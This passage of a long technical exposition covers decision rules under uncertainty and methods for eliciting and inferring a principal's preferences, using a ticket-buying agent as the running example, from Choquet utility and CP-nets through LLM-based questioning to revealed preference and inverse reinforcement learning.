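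Explaining Ellsberg's choices means giving up independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their ranking. When the probability of the trip ranges from 10% to 70%, the agent prefers A to B. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the principal gets her ticket or a side bet that costs her 20 euros if she travels and 160 if she doesn't. Combined with B, the side bet gives an average bill of 90 euros whether or not she travels. Combined with A, it gives an average of 60 euros if she travels and 130 if she doesn't, or 123 overall at the 10% end of the range. The agent now prefers the combination with B, because the side bet protects her against the uncertainty in B.

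*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that maxmin expected utility satisfies only a weaker version of independence, in which the thing mixed in must be the same in every state. Ordinary minimax regret satisfies full independence, because mixing every ticket on the menu with the side bet halves all the regrets and keeps their order the same. But unlike maxmin expected utility, minimax regret depends on the menu.

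A further weakness of maxmin expected utility is that a probability is either in the set or out of it. The 2013 paper instead attaches a weight to each probability measure. For each act, the agent calculates the average regret under each measure, multiplies it by the measure's weight, and takes the largest result. It then chooses the act for which this figure is smallest. Suppose it considers only chances of 10% and 70%. With equal weights of 1, the figures are 90 for A, 48 for B and 98 for waiting, so the agent buys B. If it comes to think 70% implausible and reduces that weight to 0.2, the figures become 90, 24 and 19.6, so it waits, even though it hasn't ruled out 70% completely.

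### Beliefs that don't add up to one

*Choquet expected utility*, which Schmeidler introduced in the same year, replaces the set of probabilities with a single function $\nu$ that gives every event a number from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets a smaller number than any event it contains. But the numbers for "the trip happens" and "the trip does not happen" needn't add up to 1.

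To calculate it, list an act's utilities from worst to best as $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n$, and let $E_i$ be the event that the act yields at least $v_i$. Then

$$CEU(a) = v_1 + (v_2 - v_1)\,\nu(E_2) + \dots + (v_n - v_{n-1})\,\nu(E_n).$$

The agent starts with the utility that the act is certain to give, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by the agent's degree of belief that it will occur. Suppose the agent's degree of belief is 0.1 that the trip will happen and 0.6 that it won't. Ticket B has a utility of at least −160, and 140 more if the trip falls through, so its value is −160 + 0.6 × 140 = −76. Waiting has a value of −96, and ticket A has a value of −100.

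These values match those from maxmin expected utility for a range of 10% to 40%, because 0.1 and 0.6 are the lowest probabilities of the two states in that range. Chu and Halpern note that the two rules agree whenever $\nu$ is a *belief function*, a standard way of recording how much the evidence supports each event. Choquet expected utility can also represent optimism. If the values of $\nu$ for the two states are 0.4 and 0.9, which sum to more than 1, each ticket gets its most favourable value in the same range, and the agent waits.

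This flexibility makes the questions harder. With ten states, a builder needs nine probabilities for expected utility but up to 1,022 numbers for the Choquet rule, one for each event that is neither impossible nor certain. It is also unclear how to explain to a customer what her answer of 0.6 means when she has given only 0.1 to the alternative.

### The case for a single probability

Expected utility avoids most of the difficulties above. Its ranking doesn't depend on the menu, it satisfies independence, and by the agent's own estimates, accepting free information never makes it do worse on average. But the builder has to supply a single probability, and the calculation treats a guess the same way as a figure based on a thousand earlier trips.

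The need for a precise probability may be a smaller problem than it seems. The agent waits at a 19% chance of travel and buys B at 21%, and few people could tell which estimate is right. But at either figure the two options differ by only 1 euro on average, so a small mistake costs little. If the agent uses 10% when the chance is really 40%, however, it waits when it should have bought B, and its principal loses 20 euros on average. For a frequent traveller, such losses may be acceptable in exchange for a simple rule. If a one-off purchase could ruin the principal, the builder has more reason to protect her against a wrong estimate.

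### One formula for many rules

Chu and Halpern's generalised expected utility is a formula that covers most of these rules. It uses three sets of values, called *domains*. One contains measures of how plausible events are, which may be probabilities or words such as "unlikely". Another contains utilities, which may also be words. The third contains *valuations*, which result from combining plausibilities with utilities, and has some way of comparing these valuations.

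Two operations do the combining. The operation $\otimes$ takes a plausibility and a utility and gives a valuation, as multiplication does in ordinary expected utility. The operation $\oplus$ combines valuations, as addition does. If $\mathrm{Pl}(u_a = x)$ is the plausibility that act $a$ yields utility $x$, then

$$GEU(a) = \bigoplus_{x} \mathrm{Pl}(u_a = x) \otimes x,$$

where $x$ runs over the utilities that the act can yield. The requirements are light. It mustn't matter in what order or grouping the agent combines valuations, and combining certainty with a utility must give back that utility.

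To turn this into maximin, the builder gives every possible event a plausibility of 1 and the impossible event a plausibility of 0. He defines $1 \otimes x$ as $x$ and $0 \otimes x$ as infinity, and lets $\oplus$ take the smaller of two values. For waiting, the agent then combines −240 and 0 and gets −240, the worse of the two utilities.

For maxmin expected utility, the agent must instead calculate an option's expected utility under each probability measure it considers. Suppose one measure gives the trip a 10% chance and another gives it 40%. Each option then has a pair of expected utilities, such as (−34, −76) for B and (−24, −96) for waiting. If the agent compares the pairs number by number, neither option is better, which is the incomplete ranking described in the first section. If it compares only the smaller number in each pair, B is better. Both rules use the same domains and operations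 and differ only in how they compare the results.

This formula can represent *every* preference relation on acts, and Chu and Halpern prove it with a construction that is almost a trick. Each outcome serves as its own utility, and each event as its own plausibility. The operation $\otimes$ pairs the states in an event with an outcome, and $\oplus$ collects the pairs into one set. For ticket B this gives "trip, pay 160" together with "no trip, pay 20", which is just a description of ticket B. Each act is thus its own expected utility, and the theorist ranks these values the same way the person ranks the acts.

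The theorem assumes that acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act. In Chu and Halpern's example, carrying a red umbrella and carrying a blue one are the same act if the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry. No version of the formula can then represent a preference for the red umbrella unless the builder includes the colour in the outcome.

### When the formula can stand in for a rule

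Representing a decision rule is harder than representing a single ranking. A rule gives an answer for every combination of tastes and beliefs it covers, and the generalised formula must match every answer without changing the tastes or beliefs. Chu and Halpern prove that this is possible exactly when the rule meets two conditions.

- It *respects utility*. If each of two acts gives the same utility in every state, the rule ranks them by those utilities.
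- It is *uniform*. If two acts yield the same utilities with the same plausibilities, the rule treats them alike. For a rule that doesn't use beliefs, the acts must have the same utility in each state.

Maximin, minimax regret and maxmin expected utility meet both conditions. Choquet expected utility isn't uniform, as this example shows. Suppose the meeting could go ahead, move to another day or disappear from the calendar. The agent is certain that the meeting will either go ahead or move, but has no evidence about which. It therefore gives a belief of 1 to any event that includes both states, and 0 to every other event.

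| | Goes ahead | Moves | Disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of act 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Utility of act 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each act yields a utility of 1 in one state, 2 in another and 3 in the third, and the agent assigns each individual state a belief of 0. The generalised formula therefore has the same inputs for both acts and gives them the same value. The Choquet formula uses beliefs about getting *at least* a certain utility. Act 2 yields at least 2 if the meeting goes ahead or moves, which has a belief of 1, so its value is 2. Act 1 yields at least 2 only if the meeting moves or disappears, which has a belief of 0, so its value is 1.

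Chu and Halpern avoid this by letting the representation change the numbers for tastes and beliefs as long as it preserves their order. Almost every rule then qualifies, including Choquet expected utility. The only remaining condition is that the rule must rank acts whose outcome is the same in every state by the utility of that outcome.

Even in the stricter sense, a representation may not describe anything the agent believes. Chu and Halpern represent minimax regret by computing plausibilities from the best utility available in each state. With the original three tickets, the plausibility of the trip is $e^{-100}$. When the seller adds ticket D, it rises to $e^{-30}$, although nobody has learned anything about the trip.

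With the general formula, a designer can write the calculation once and replace the domains, the operations or the comparison to suit agents whose information comes in different forms. Chu and Halpern match each of Savage's first six postulates to a condition on these parts, so the designer can choose which conditions to impose. For instance, he could require transitivity without requiring the agent to compare every pair of options.

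But he can't use the formula to decide which conditions he wants, because it can reproduce any ranking, including one that puts a 240-euro ticket above an identical one for 100 euros. Chu and Halpern accept that it offers no guidelines for making decisions. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted a framework for studying rules rather than another rule.

### Agents that have only rankings

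Some researchers have tried to avoid numbers altogether. In 1994 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed a logic for *qualitative decision theory*, in which the agent has two rankings of the possible states of the world, one by how normal they are and one by how much the principal would like them. The agent works out what is normally true given what it knows, then aims for the best result compatible with that.

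If trips like this one normally fall through, the agent assumes this one will too and waits. If the client then confirms the meeting, and confirmed meetings normally take place, the agent instead assumes the trip will go ahead and buys A. Both steps need only rules of thumb, which are much easier to get from a customer than probabilities.

The drawback is that the agent can't weigh a small chance against a large loss. If the last-minute fare rose from 240 euros to 24,000, it would still wait, because a cancelled trip would still be the normal case. It would also never buy B, because it always plans for one state and B is a compromise that isn't the best ticket in either.

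*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) covers the case where the agent knows what each option will bring but has only a few general statements about the principal's tastes. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) stores statements such as "other things equal, I prefer the train". For each attribute, the principal names the other attributes that affect her preference, and ranks the attribute's values for each combination of those other attributes' values.

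Take tickets with three attributes: train or plane, refundable or fixed fare, and window or aisle seat. The principal makes three statements.

1. Other things equal, I prefer the train to the plane.
2. Other things equal, I prefer a refundable fare to a fixed one.
3. Other things equal, I prefer a window seat on a train and an aisle seat on a plane.

Brafman and Domshlak point out that someone who says she prefers one kind of car to another might mean that she prefers any car of the first kind to any of the second, that she prefers a typical car of the first kind to a typical one of the second, or that she prefers the first kind when the cars are otherwise identical. They regard the last reading, "other things equal", as the most conservative. An agent that uses it is less likely to credit the principal with preferences she doesn't have. For example, if she says she prefers trains to planes,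 the agent is less likely to conclude that she would prefer a 12-hour train journey to a one-hour flight.

The agent finds the best ticket by choosing a value for each attribute in order, starting with those that don't depend on others. It chooses the train and a refundable fare, then a window seat, which the traveller prefers on trains. If there are no trains, it chooses the plane and a refundable fare, then an aisle seat. The work grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the method is practical for long lists. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses it to rearrange the images and notes in a medical record each time the reader opens or closes one.

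The statements also imply some things the principal never said. For a given fare, she must rank the four combinations of transport and seat as follows:

train, window > train, aisle > plane, aisle > plane, window.

The middle step follows from her first statement, because the two tickets differ only in the means of transport. So she must prefer a train with the wrong seat to a plane with the right one. In any CP-net, a preference about one attribute takes priority in this way over the preferences that depend on that attribute, which Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising. A builder would be wise to check with her that she does prefer the train in this case.

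### What the statements leave open

Suppose the refundable train tickets have sold out, and two options remain:

- a train with a window seat and a fixed fare
- a plane with an aisle seat and a refundable fare.

The principal prefers the train and prefers the refund, but hasn't said which matters more. The agent therefore can't choose between a non-refundable train ticket and a refundable ticket for other transport, because her statements allow either to rank higher. Of the 28 pairs among the eight kinds of ticket, six can't be ranked for this reason. Many utility functions fit her statements, and a later section discusses agents that use all of them.

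With more attributes, the agent may struggle to find out whether the statements rank a pair. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this question is NP-hard even when no attribute depends on itself through a chain of others, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Sorting a whole list of tickets is easy, though. Brafman and Domshlak explain that the agent only has to avoid putting a ticket above one that the principal's statements rank higher, so it may place unranked pairs in either order. But a customer who sees the sorted list can't tell which parts of the order come from her statements and which come from the software.

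A principal can also contradict herself without noticing. Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one ranking fits her statements if no attribute depends on itself through others and she always has a strict preference. This guarantee fails once she may answer "I don't mind". For example, a man may not mind whether he takes the train or the plane, but want a window seat on the train and an aisle seat on the plane. His first answer means that the train and the plane are equally good to him if the seat is the same. A window seat on the train is therefore as good as a window seat on the plane, and an aisle seat on the train is as good as an aisle seat on the plane. Since he prefers the aisle on the plane, he must also prefer it on the train, which contradicts what he said.

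The customer reasonably wants his seat to suit the transport. Boutilier and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, combining seat and transport into a single attribute, so that he ranks "train with a window seat" and the other three combinations directly. A builder who puts a "no preference" button on a form has to allow for customers like him.

CP-nets of this kind also leave out risk, since Boutilier and colleagues assume that the outcome of each choice is certain. The principal's preference for refundable fares combines her dislike of losing money with her doubt about whether she will travel. If the client confirms the meeting, an agent that maximises expected utility can raise its estimate of the chance that she will travel and switch to ticket A. An agent with only her three statements will keep looking for a refundable fare, unless she made that preference conditional on the client's answer.

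## Asking the principal

The agent could have asked one more question to learn whether the principal cared more about taking the train or getting a refund. An agent that maximises expected utility also has to ask about trade-offs, risk and how likely the trip is. It makes sense to start with the questions people find easiest.

### From attributes to weights

The agent first checks that its list of attributes is complete. If the list is price, arrival time and comfort, it can ask the principal whether she could still prefer one of two tickets that were the same in all three. She may not think of anything, so the agent should also show her some real tickets and ask what is wrong with them. She would probably object to a 4 a.m. train as soon as she saw it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant who was asked what a valid email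 address looks like wrote that it should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu".

Next she ranks the levels of each attribute. The agent has to check that each ranking holds whatever the levels of the other attributes, a condition called *preferential independence*. Brafman and Domshlak point out that one attribute can be independent of another without the reverse being true. Their car buyer always prefers the cheaper of two cars of the same brand, but she prefers a Toyota among cheap cars and a BMW among expensive ones. So the agent can ask her about price alone, but it has to specify the price when it asks about brand.

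Suppose the principal's rankings are simple, and the tickets on sale fall within these limits.

| Attribute | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 180 euros | 80 euros |
| Arrival | 10 minutes before the meeting | an hour before |
| Comfort | no seat | reserved seat |

The agent asks the principal to imagine a ticket that is worst on every attribute and to say which attribute she would improve first. She picks price, then arrival, then comfort.

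To find out how much more one improvement matters than another, the agent asks about trade-offs. One ticket costs 180 euros and arrives an hour before the meeting. At what price would she be just as happy with a ticket that arrives ten minutes before? She says 120 euros, so the better arrival time is worth 60 euros to her. A similar question shows that the seat is worth 40. The three improvements are worth 100, 60 and 40 euros, and dividing each by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (This assumes that each euro matters equally within the range and that the utilities of the attributes add up.)

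The agent can now score any ticket, giving each attribute 0 at its worst level and 1 at its best.

| Ticket | Price score | Arrival score | Comfort score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late train with a seat, 100 euros | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Early train without a seat, 140 euros | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Early train with a seat, 150 euros | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

It should buy the third ticket. That costs 50 euros more than the first, but she values the extra time at 60.

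The weights are valid only for these ranges. If the most expensive ticket cost 280 euros, price would get a weight of about 0.67, although her tastes would be the same. So asking her to rate the importance of price from 1 to 10 is a mistake. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) similarly asked people to rank the features of news articles by importance, and turned the rankings into weights. The weights predicted people's choices of articles poorly.

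### Gambles and probabilities

The trade-offs all involved guaranteed outcomes, so they don't show how she feels about risk. The agent could infer this from the calibration gamble, in which she was indifferent between a sure bill of 100 euros and a 75% chance of paying nothing with a 25% chance of paying 240. But people often treat a sure outcome differently from a very likely one, as Allais's choices suggested. Psychologists call this the *certainty effect*.

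The agent can test for it by repeating the question without a sure thing. It offers her either a 20% chance of paying 100 euros or a 15% chance of paying nothing. In both cases, she otherwise pays 240 euros. Since 15% is three quarters of 20%, the independence axiom requires her to be indifferent again. If she clearly prefers the chance of paying nothing, then certainty made the 100-euro bill look better, and its utility of 0.75 is too high. The opposite preference would mean that 0.75 is too low.

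In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a *trade-off method* that compares two gambles, rather than a gamble and a sure thing. The agent describes two gambles on a coin toss, leaves one amount blank, and asks the principal what amount would make them equally good.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | pay nothing | pay 240 |
| Second gamble | pay ? | pay 210 |

She says 100 euros. For her, then, paying 100 euros instead of nothing on heads exactly cancels out saving 30 euros on tails. The agent now changes "pay nothing" to "pay 100" and asks again, and she says 170. If $w$ is the weight she gives to heads and $w'$ the weight she gives to tails, her answers mean that

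$$w\,[u(0)-u(100)] = w'\,[u(210)-u(240)] = w\,[u(100)-u(170)].$$

The weight $w$ cancels, so going from a bill of 0 to 100 is exactly as bad for her as going from 100 to 170. This holds even if she treats heads as a 40% chance, or if the agent replaces the coin with an event whose probability nobody knows.

The remedy is only partial. Each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The principal also has to keep four sums of money in mind, and her answers may still depend on how the agent words the gambles.

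The method measures only utilities, so the agent has to ask the principal about her beliefs separately. It can ask how likely she is to travel and, a little later, how likely the trip is to fall through. If she says 10% and 80%, she has to revise one of them. Bets on the trip are a useful second check, but they can't replace the direct question, because the freelancer's bets implied a 10% chance when she believed 50%.

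### Reading the choices back

Before buying anything, the agent tells the principal what her answers imply. It might say that it would pay 50 euros more for her to arrive an hour early instead of ten minutes early. If that seems wrong to her, at least one of her earlier answers needs to change, and she can say which.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested letting people correct a program's statements about their tastes. In one experiment, 450 people said which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked films to watch. Everyone made 20 choices. In some groups, the program responded to each choice with three statements, which the person could correct. One group could only keep or delete each statement, while another could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

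For the dilemmas, the corrections improved predictions of a person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points in the first group and 2.3 in the second. For the films, the scale improved predictions by 2.6 points, but keeping or deleting statements didn't help. The corrections were most useful when the program had seen few choices.

The people who kept or deleted statements about films preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, although it predicted no better than the one that didn't. So a principal's approval of a description of herself is weak evidence that the description is accurate. An agent would do better to read back particular purchases, such as the 150-euro ticket, which she can compare with what she would have bought.

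### When the question changes the answer

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people can choose one bet over another and still put a higher price on the one they rejected. One of their pairs was roughly as follows, in dollars:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 99% | 4 | 1 | 3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | 16 | 2 | 3.94 |

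Many people would rather play a bet they are likely to win than a long shot with a larger prize, but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely win. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when setting a price and on the chance of winning when choosing a bet.

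This *preference reversal* matters for the weights above because the principal gave them as prices. An agent can check those prices by offering her a choice. She said the seat was worth 40 euros, so she should take it if it costs 25 euros extra. If she chooses to stand, her choice is inconsistent with the price she gave.

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready answer and build one while someone questions them, in a way that depends on the question. If he is right, she may have had no earlier preference that would make one of her answers correct and the other a mistake, so the agent can't settle the disagreement by measuring more carefully. It could favour the choice over the price, since its job is to choose tickets, but that is a decision about how to serve her, and she might reasonably want a say in it.

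The claim is more plausible for unfamiliar comparisons than for familiar ones. A woman who has caught many early trains probably knew she hated them before anyone asked. Li and colleagues also looked for signs that questions from a language model had changed people's preferences. They compared how often people answered "yes" in later judgements, after either being questioned by the model or only writing down what they wanted, and found no such effect. This comparison of group proportions would have missed individual changes that cancelled out.

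### Asking only what affects the choice

The full procedure takes far more questions than most people will answer to buy a train ticket. The agent needs far fewer if it only has to choose from the tickets on sale. In 2003 Tianhan Wang and Craig Boutilier proposed a way to select questions by regret, and in 2006 Boutilier and three co-authors extended the approach to problems with very many options.

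The agent keeps the set $U$ of all utility functions that fit the answers so far. If $M$ is the set of tickets on sale, the *maximum regret* of recommending ticket $x$ is

$$MR(x) = \max_{u \in U}\ \max_{y \in M}\ [u(y) - u(x)].$$

The agent uses the regret calculation from the previous section, but is now unsure of the principal's tastes instead of the state. It again recommends the ticket with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is above a threshold set in advance, the agent asks the question that would reduce it most if the principal gave the less helpful answer.

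A new customer is choosing among the same three trains. She has said only that the cut in price from 180 to 80 euros matters most to her. Let $t$ be the value in euros of arriving an hour early, and $c$ the value of a seat. The agent knows only that both are between 0 and 100. Her utilities are $c - 100$ for the late train with a seat, $t - 140$ for the early train without one, and $t + c - 150$ for the early train with one.

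| Ticket | Maximum regret at the start | After she would pay 50 for time | After she would pay 10 for a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late train with a seat | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Early train without a seat | 140 | 90 | 90 |
| Early train with a seat | 50 | 10 | 0 |

At the start, the agent would recommend the early train with a seat, at a maximum regret of 50 euros. The regret is that high if she doesn't care about arriving early, because the late train would have saved her 50 euros. The agent considers two questions. If it asks whether she would pay 50 euros for a seat, its smallest maximum regret could still be 50 euros after either answer. If it asks whether she would pay 50 euros to arrive early, its smallest maximum regret falls to 10 euros either way, because after a "no" it can recommend the late train. So it asks about arriving early, and she says yes.

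With a threshold of 10 euros, the agent would stop here. With a threshold of 5, it asks whether she would pay the 10 euros that a seat costs on the early train, because she might value the seat at less. She says yes. The maximum regret of the early train with a seat is now zero, although the agent knows only that $t$ is at least 50 and $c$ is at least 10. The long procedure would have established that they were 60 and 40, but the purchase would have been the same.

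With more attributes, an agent can't examine every possible question. In the 2006 paper's shortcut, the agent asks about something that affects the comparison between the current recommendation and the alternative against which its regret is largest. In the first round that alternative was the late train with a seat. The two tickets differ in price and arrival time, so the agent would again have asked about the value of arriving early.

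The threshold should reflect how much the principal dislikes questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this with $n$ yes/no preferences, $k$ questions and $B$ wrong guesses about the rest, and sets the user's utility at

$$U(k,B) = n - k - B.$$

A question then burdens her as much as a wrong guess. If the agent tosses a coin instead of asking, it is wrong half the time, so a question about one preference adds a burden of 1 and avoids an expected burden of at most 0.5 on that preference. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the agent guess other preferences. The ratio needn't be one to one. For an expensive ticket, a few seconds of typing probably burden her much less than a mistake.

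The regret method treats every answer as certain. If the customer says she would pay 50 euros to arrive early when she would really pay only 45, the agent discards her true utility function and reports a regret of zero on a ticket that loses her 5 euros. A *Bayesian* agent avoids this by treating her answers as noisy evidence. It assigns a probability to each possible utility function and updates these probabilities as she answers. But when an agent averages over utility functions, its decision can depend on how it represents them, a problem that Boutilier (2003) identified and a later section discusses.

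### Questions from a language model

A language model can put these questions in ordinary words and understand the replies, but it rarely asks unless told to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), four open-source models responded to 0.8% to 2.0% of vague requests with a question, and three closed frontier models did so for 1.6% to 8.8%. Larger models were not consistently better. Prompting made a model ask more often but did not make its questions more efficient.

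Li and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons of ways to ask people for their preferences. They gave 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences about news articles, email addresses or when it is ethical to steal bread. Some people wrote a description, some answered questions from GPT-4, and some in the news task labelled articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases. Its questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that rewards speed. Yes/no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few people to establish a significant difference. People found answering yes/no questions less tiring than writing.

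Handa and colleagues then combined a language model with a Bayesian one in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. The Bayesian model keeps many candidate sets of weights for these features, and assumes that a person with utility function $u$ chooses article $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

The principal has a 73% chance of choosing the better article when the utilities differ by 1 and a 95% chance when they differ by 3, so one odd answer doesn't rule out any set of weights. The system selects the comparison with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, and GPT-4 phrases it as a question.

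Between 39 and 48 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons. But the best results came from comparisons that the Bayesian model both selected and interpreted. Given the same answers, the model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. It still needed GPT-4 to word the comparisons, because people did much worse when they had to interpret the lists of features themselves.

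This suggests that the language model should handle the conversation while a separate program keeps track of the utilities. Another reason for this split is that a language model can be less accurate when a comparison depends on numerical trade-offs, as *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) found. If the language model must do some of the judging, it should probably compare options in pairs. In *LILO* (2025), utility estimates based on a model's pairwise comparisons were more reliable than scores it gave directly.

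*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and chooses among several kinds of question, including pairwise comparisons, questions about firm rules and questions about which of two attributes matters more. It can also use free text as evidence about the weights. It selects the questions that should most reduce its uncertainty about the *ranking* of the options. This suits a ticket agent better than OPEN's aim of learning the weights, because the value of a seat doesn't affect the ranking if every train on sale has one.

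They tested it on five types of simulated investor, with 75 portfolios to choose from and 50 runs for each type. After five rounds, its average regret was 0.038, more than 90% lower than that of OPEN and of another earlier system. In the early rounds, it also did at least as well as unaided language models, whether these asked open questions or asked for comparisons. Much of its lead over the earlier systems was present after one round, and came from starting with survey data about other investors and from searching for relevant attributes. In longer conversations, a version restricted to comparisons ended with lower regret for two of the five types.

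Another language model played those investors. Their utilities were weighted sums, as the system assumes, with hidden weights. Because the weights were fixed, the investors couldn't construct their preferences during the conversation. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to later work, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well the system would serve a real traveller.

Two experiments with people are evidence against relying on free expression. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written prompts with choices and found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as a prompt. The gap between the two methods was largest among people who showed more of the patterns that Allais described. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each, and a model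 then predicted their value-laden decisions from the transcripts. It did no better than a model given no information about the person, or than guessing the majority's answer. For most of the errors, the transcript contained nothing that favoured one option over the other. The transcripts did help to identify people's personality types.

So free conversation has not beaten well-chosen structured questions at predicting what people choose. It did better than comparisons when a language model made the predictions on its own, and it may still be the best way to discover a missing attribute. Buying a ticket is also simpler than most of the decisions in that interview study, and a traveller can give the agent a usable constraint such as "never before seven". The best format may change during the conversation. *When and How to Ask* (2026) reports a user study in which people's choice between questions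 about attributes and questions about particular items depended on the stage of the dialogue.

A builder can't simply let customers pick the format, because Ellis and Huang's subjects often chose the less accurate one. Customers also may not want the format they rate higher. Most respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) said a conversation with an AI captured their views better than a standard survey, but many would rather take the survey next time. The preference for the survey was strongest among those who had typed their answers, while people who had chosen to speak to the AI mostly wanted another conversation.

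## Inferring utilities from what the principal does

An agent can avoid asking its principal most questions by studying what she has already bought. A record of purchases takes none of her time, and it shows how she chose when her own money was at stake. But the record is easy to misread. Someone who didn't know a ticket was refundable looks like someone who dislikes refundable tickets, and the freelancer's purchases looked just like those of a woman with different beliefs.

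### Could any utility function fit the record?

Before inferring the principal's utilities, the agent can check whether any utility function fits what she did. Economists use the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* to test this on records of quantities bought at known prices. Suppose the principal made these purchases, with prices in euros.

| | Price of a train journey | Price of a hotel night | What she bought | What she paid | Cost of the other month's purchases |
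|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 100 | 1 journey, 2 nights | 250 | 200 |
| April | 100 | 50 | 2 journeys, 1 night | 250 | 200 |

In March she chose one journey and two nights, although two journeys and one night would have been 50 euros cheaper, so she seems to have preferred the first combination. In April she chose two journeys and one night, although one journey and two nights would have been 50 euros cheaper. No utility function that rises with the number of journeys and nights fits her choices in both months.

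One purchase is *revealed preferred* to another if the other would have cost no more when the principal made the first. The axiom applies to chains of these comparisons. If a chain leads from purchase $i$ to purchase $j$, then $i$ must have cost at least as much as $j$ when she bought $j$.

Afriat's theorem states that a finite record passes this test exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits every purchase in it. It also gives a way to find suitable utilities. If $x_i$ is the $i$th purchase and $p_i$ the prices she faced, the agent looks for numbers $u_i$ and positive weights $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of purchases,

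$$u_i - u_j \le \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j).$$

The product $p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$ is how much more purchase $i$ would have cost than purchase $j$ at the prices at the time of $j$. It is −50 whether $i$ is the March purchase and $j$ the April one, or the reverse. The March purchase must therefore have a lower utility than the April purchase and also a higher one, which is impossible.

Suppose she had instead bought two journeys in March, when they were cheap, and two nights in April. The product would then be +100 both ways, and many utilities would satisfy the inequalities, including equal ones. So an agent learns little about her tastes from a record that passes.

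A record that fails the test doesn't show that she is irrational either, because the test assumes that her tastes and circumstances stayed the same. She may have had a two-day meeting in March and two short ones in April. A builder who didn't record the purpose of each trip can't check that assumption.

### Choices with some noise in them

A single wrong click can make a long record fail Afriat's test. Most methods for learning from choices therefore use probabilities. In the *softmax* model, a person facing a menu $M$ chooses option $x$ with probability

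$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{\sum_{y \in M} e^{\beta u(y)}}.$$

The principal is more likely to choose better options, but she sometimes picks a worse one. The *consistency parameter* $\beta$ determines how often. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always takes the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the formula Handa and colleagues used to interpret people's choices of articles.

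For two options, the model implies that

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = \beta\,[u(x)-u(y)].$$

Suppose the principal has chosen between waiting and ticket B many times in the same circumstances, and waited 73% of the time. The left side is then about 1. Waiting may be worth 10 euros more to her than ticket B, with $\beta$ equal to 0.1, or 100 euros more, with $\beta$ equal to 0.01. The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the utility difference, so the agent can't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

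This often does no harm, because doubling every utility doesn't change which ticket is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an agent with the wrong value of $\beta$ still ranks her options correctly, if the softmax model is otherwise right and a single value applies to all her choices.

But people are more careful about some choices than others. Suppose she picks her seat in a hurry and takes the window 60% of the time. If the agent uses the $\beta$ of 0.1 it learned from her tickets, it concludes that the window is worth about 4 euros to her. If her $\beta$ for seats is really 0.02, the window is worth about 20 euros, and the agent would be wrong to give it up to save 10 euros.

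### From single choices to plans

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from a sequence of their actions. For example, a principal booking a trip might wait on Monday, check on Wednesday whether the client has confirmed, and then either buy a ticket or not. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

The method represents her behaviour as a *policy*, which gives the action she takes in each situation. (The literature calls these situations "states", but she can influence them, unlike the states in the ticket table.) A *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each step, depending on the situation $s_t$, her action $a_t$ and the situation that follows. Her total is

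$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives the reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected total. In the inverse problem, it receives the policy and looks for the reward function.

Ng and Russell began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every policy then has a total reward of zero and none beats the principal's. This holds whether she buys the cheapest ticket or wastes her money.

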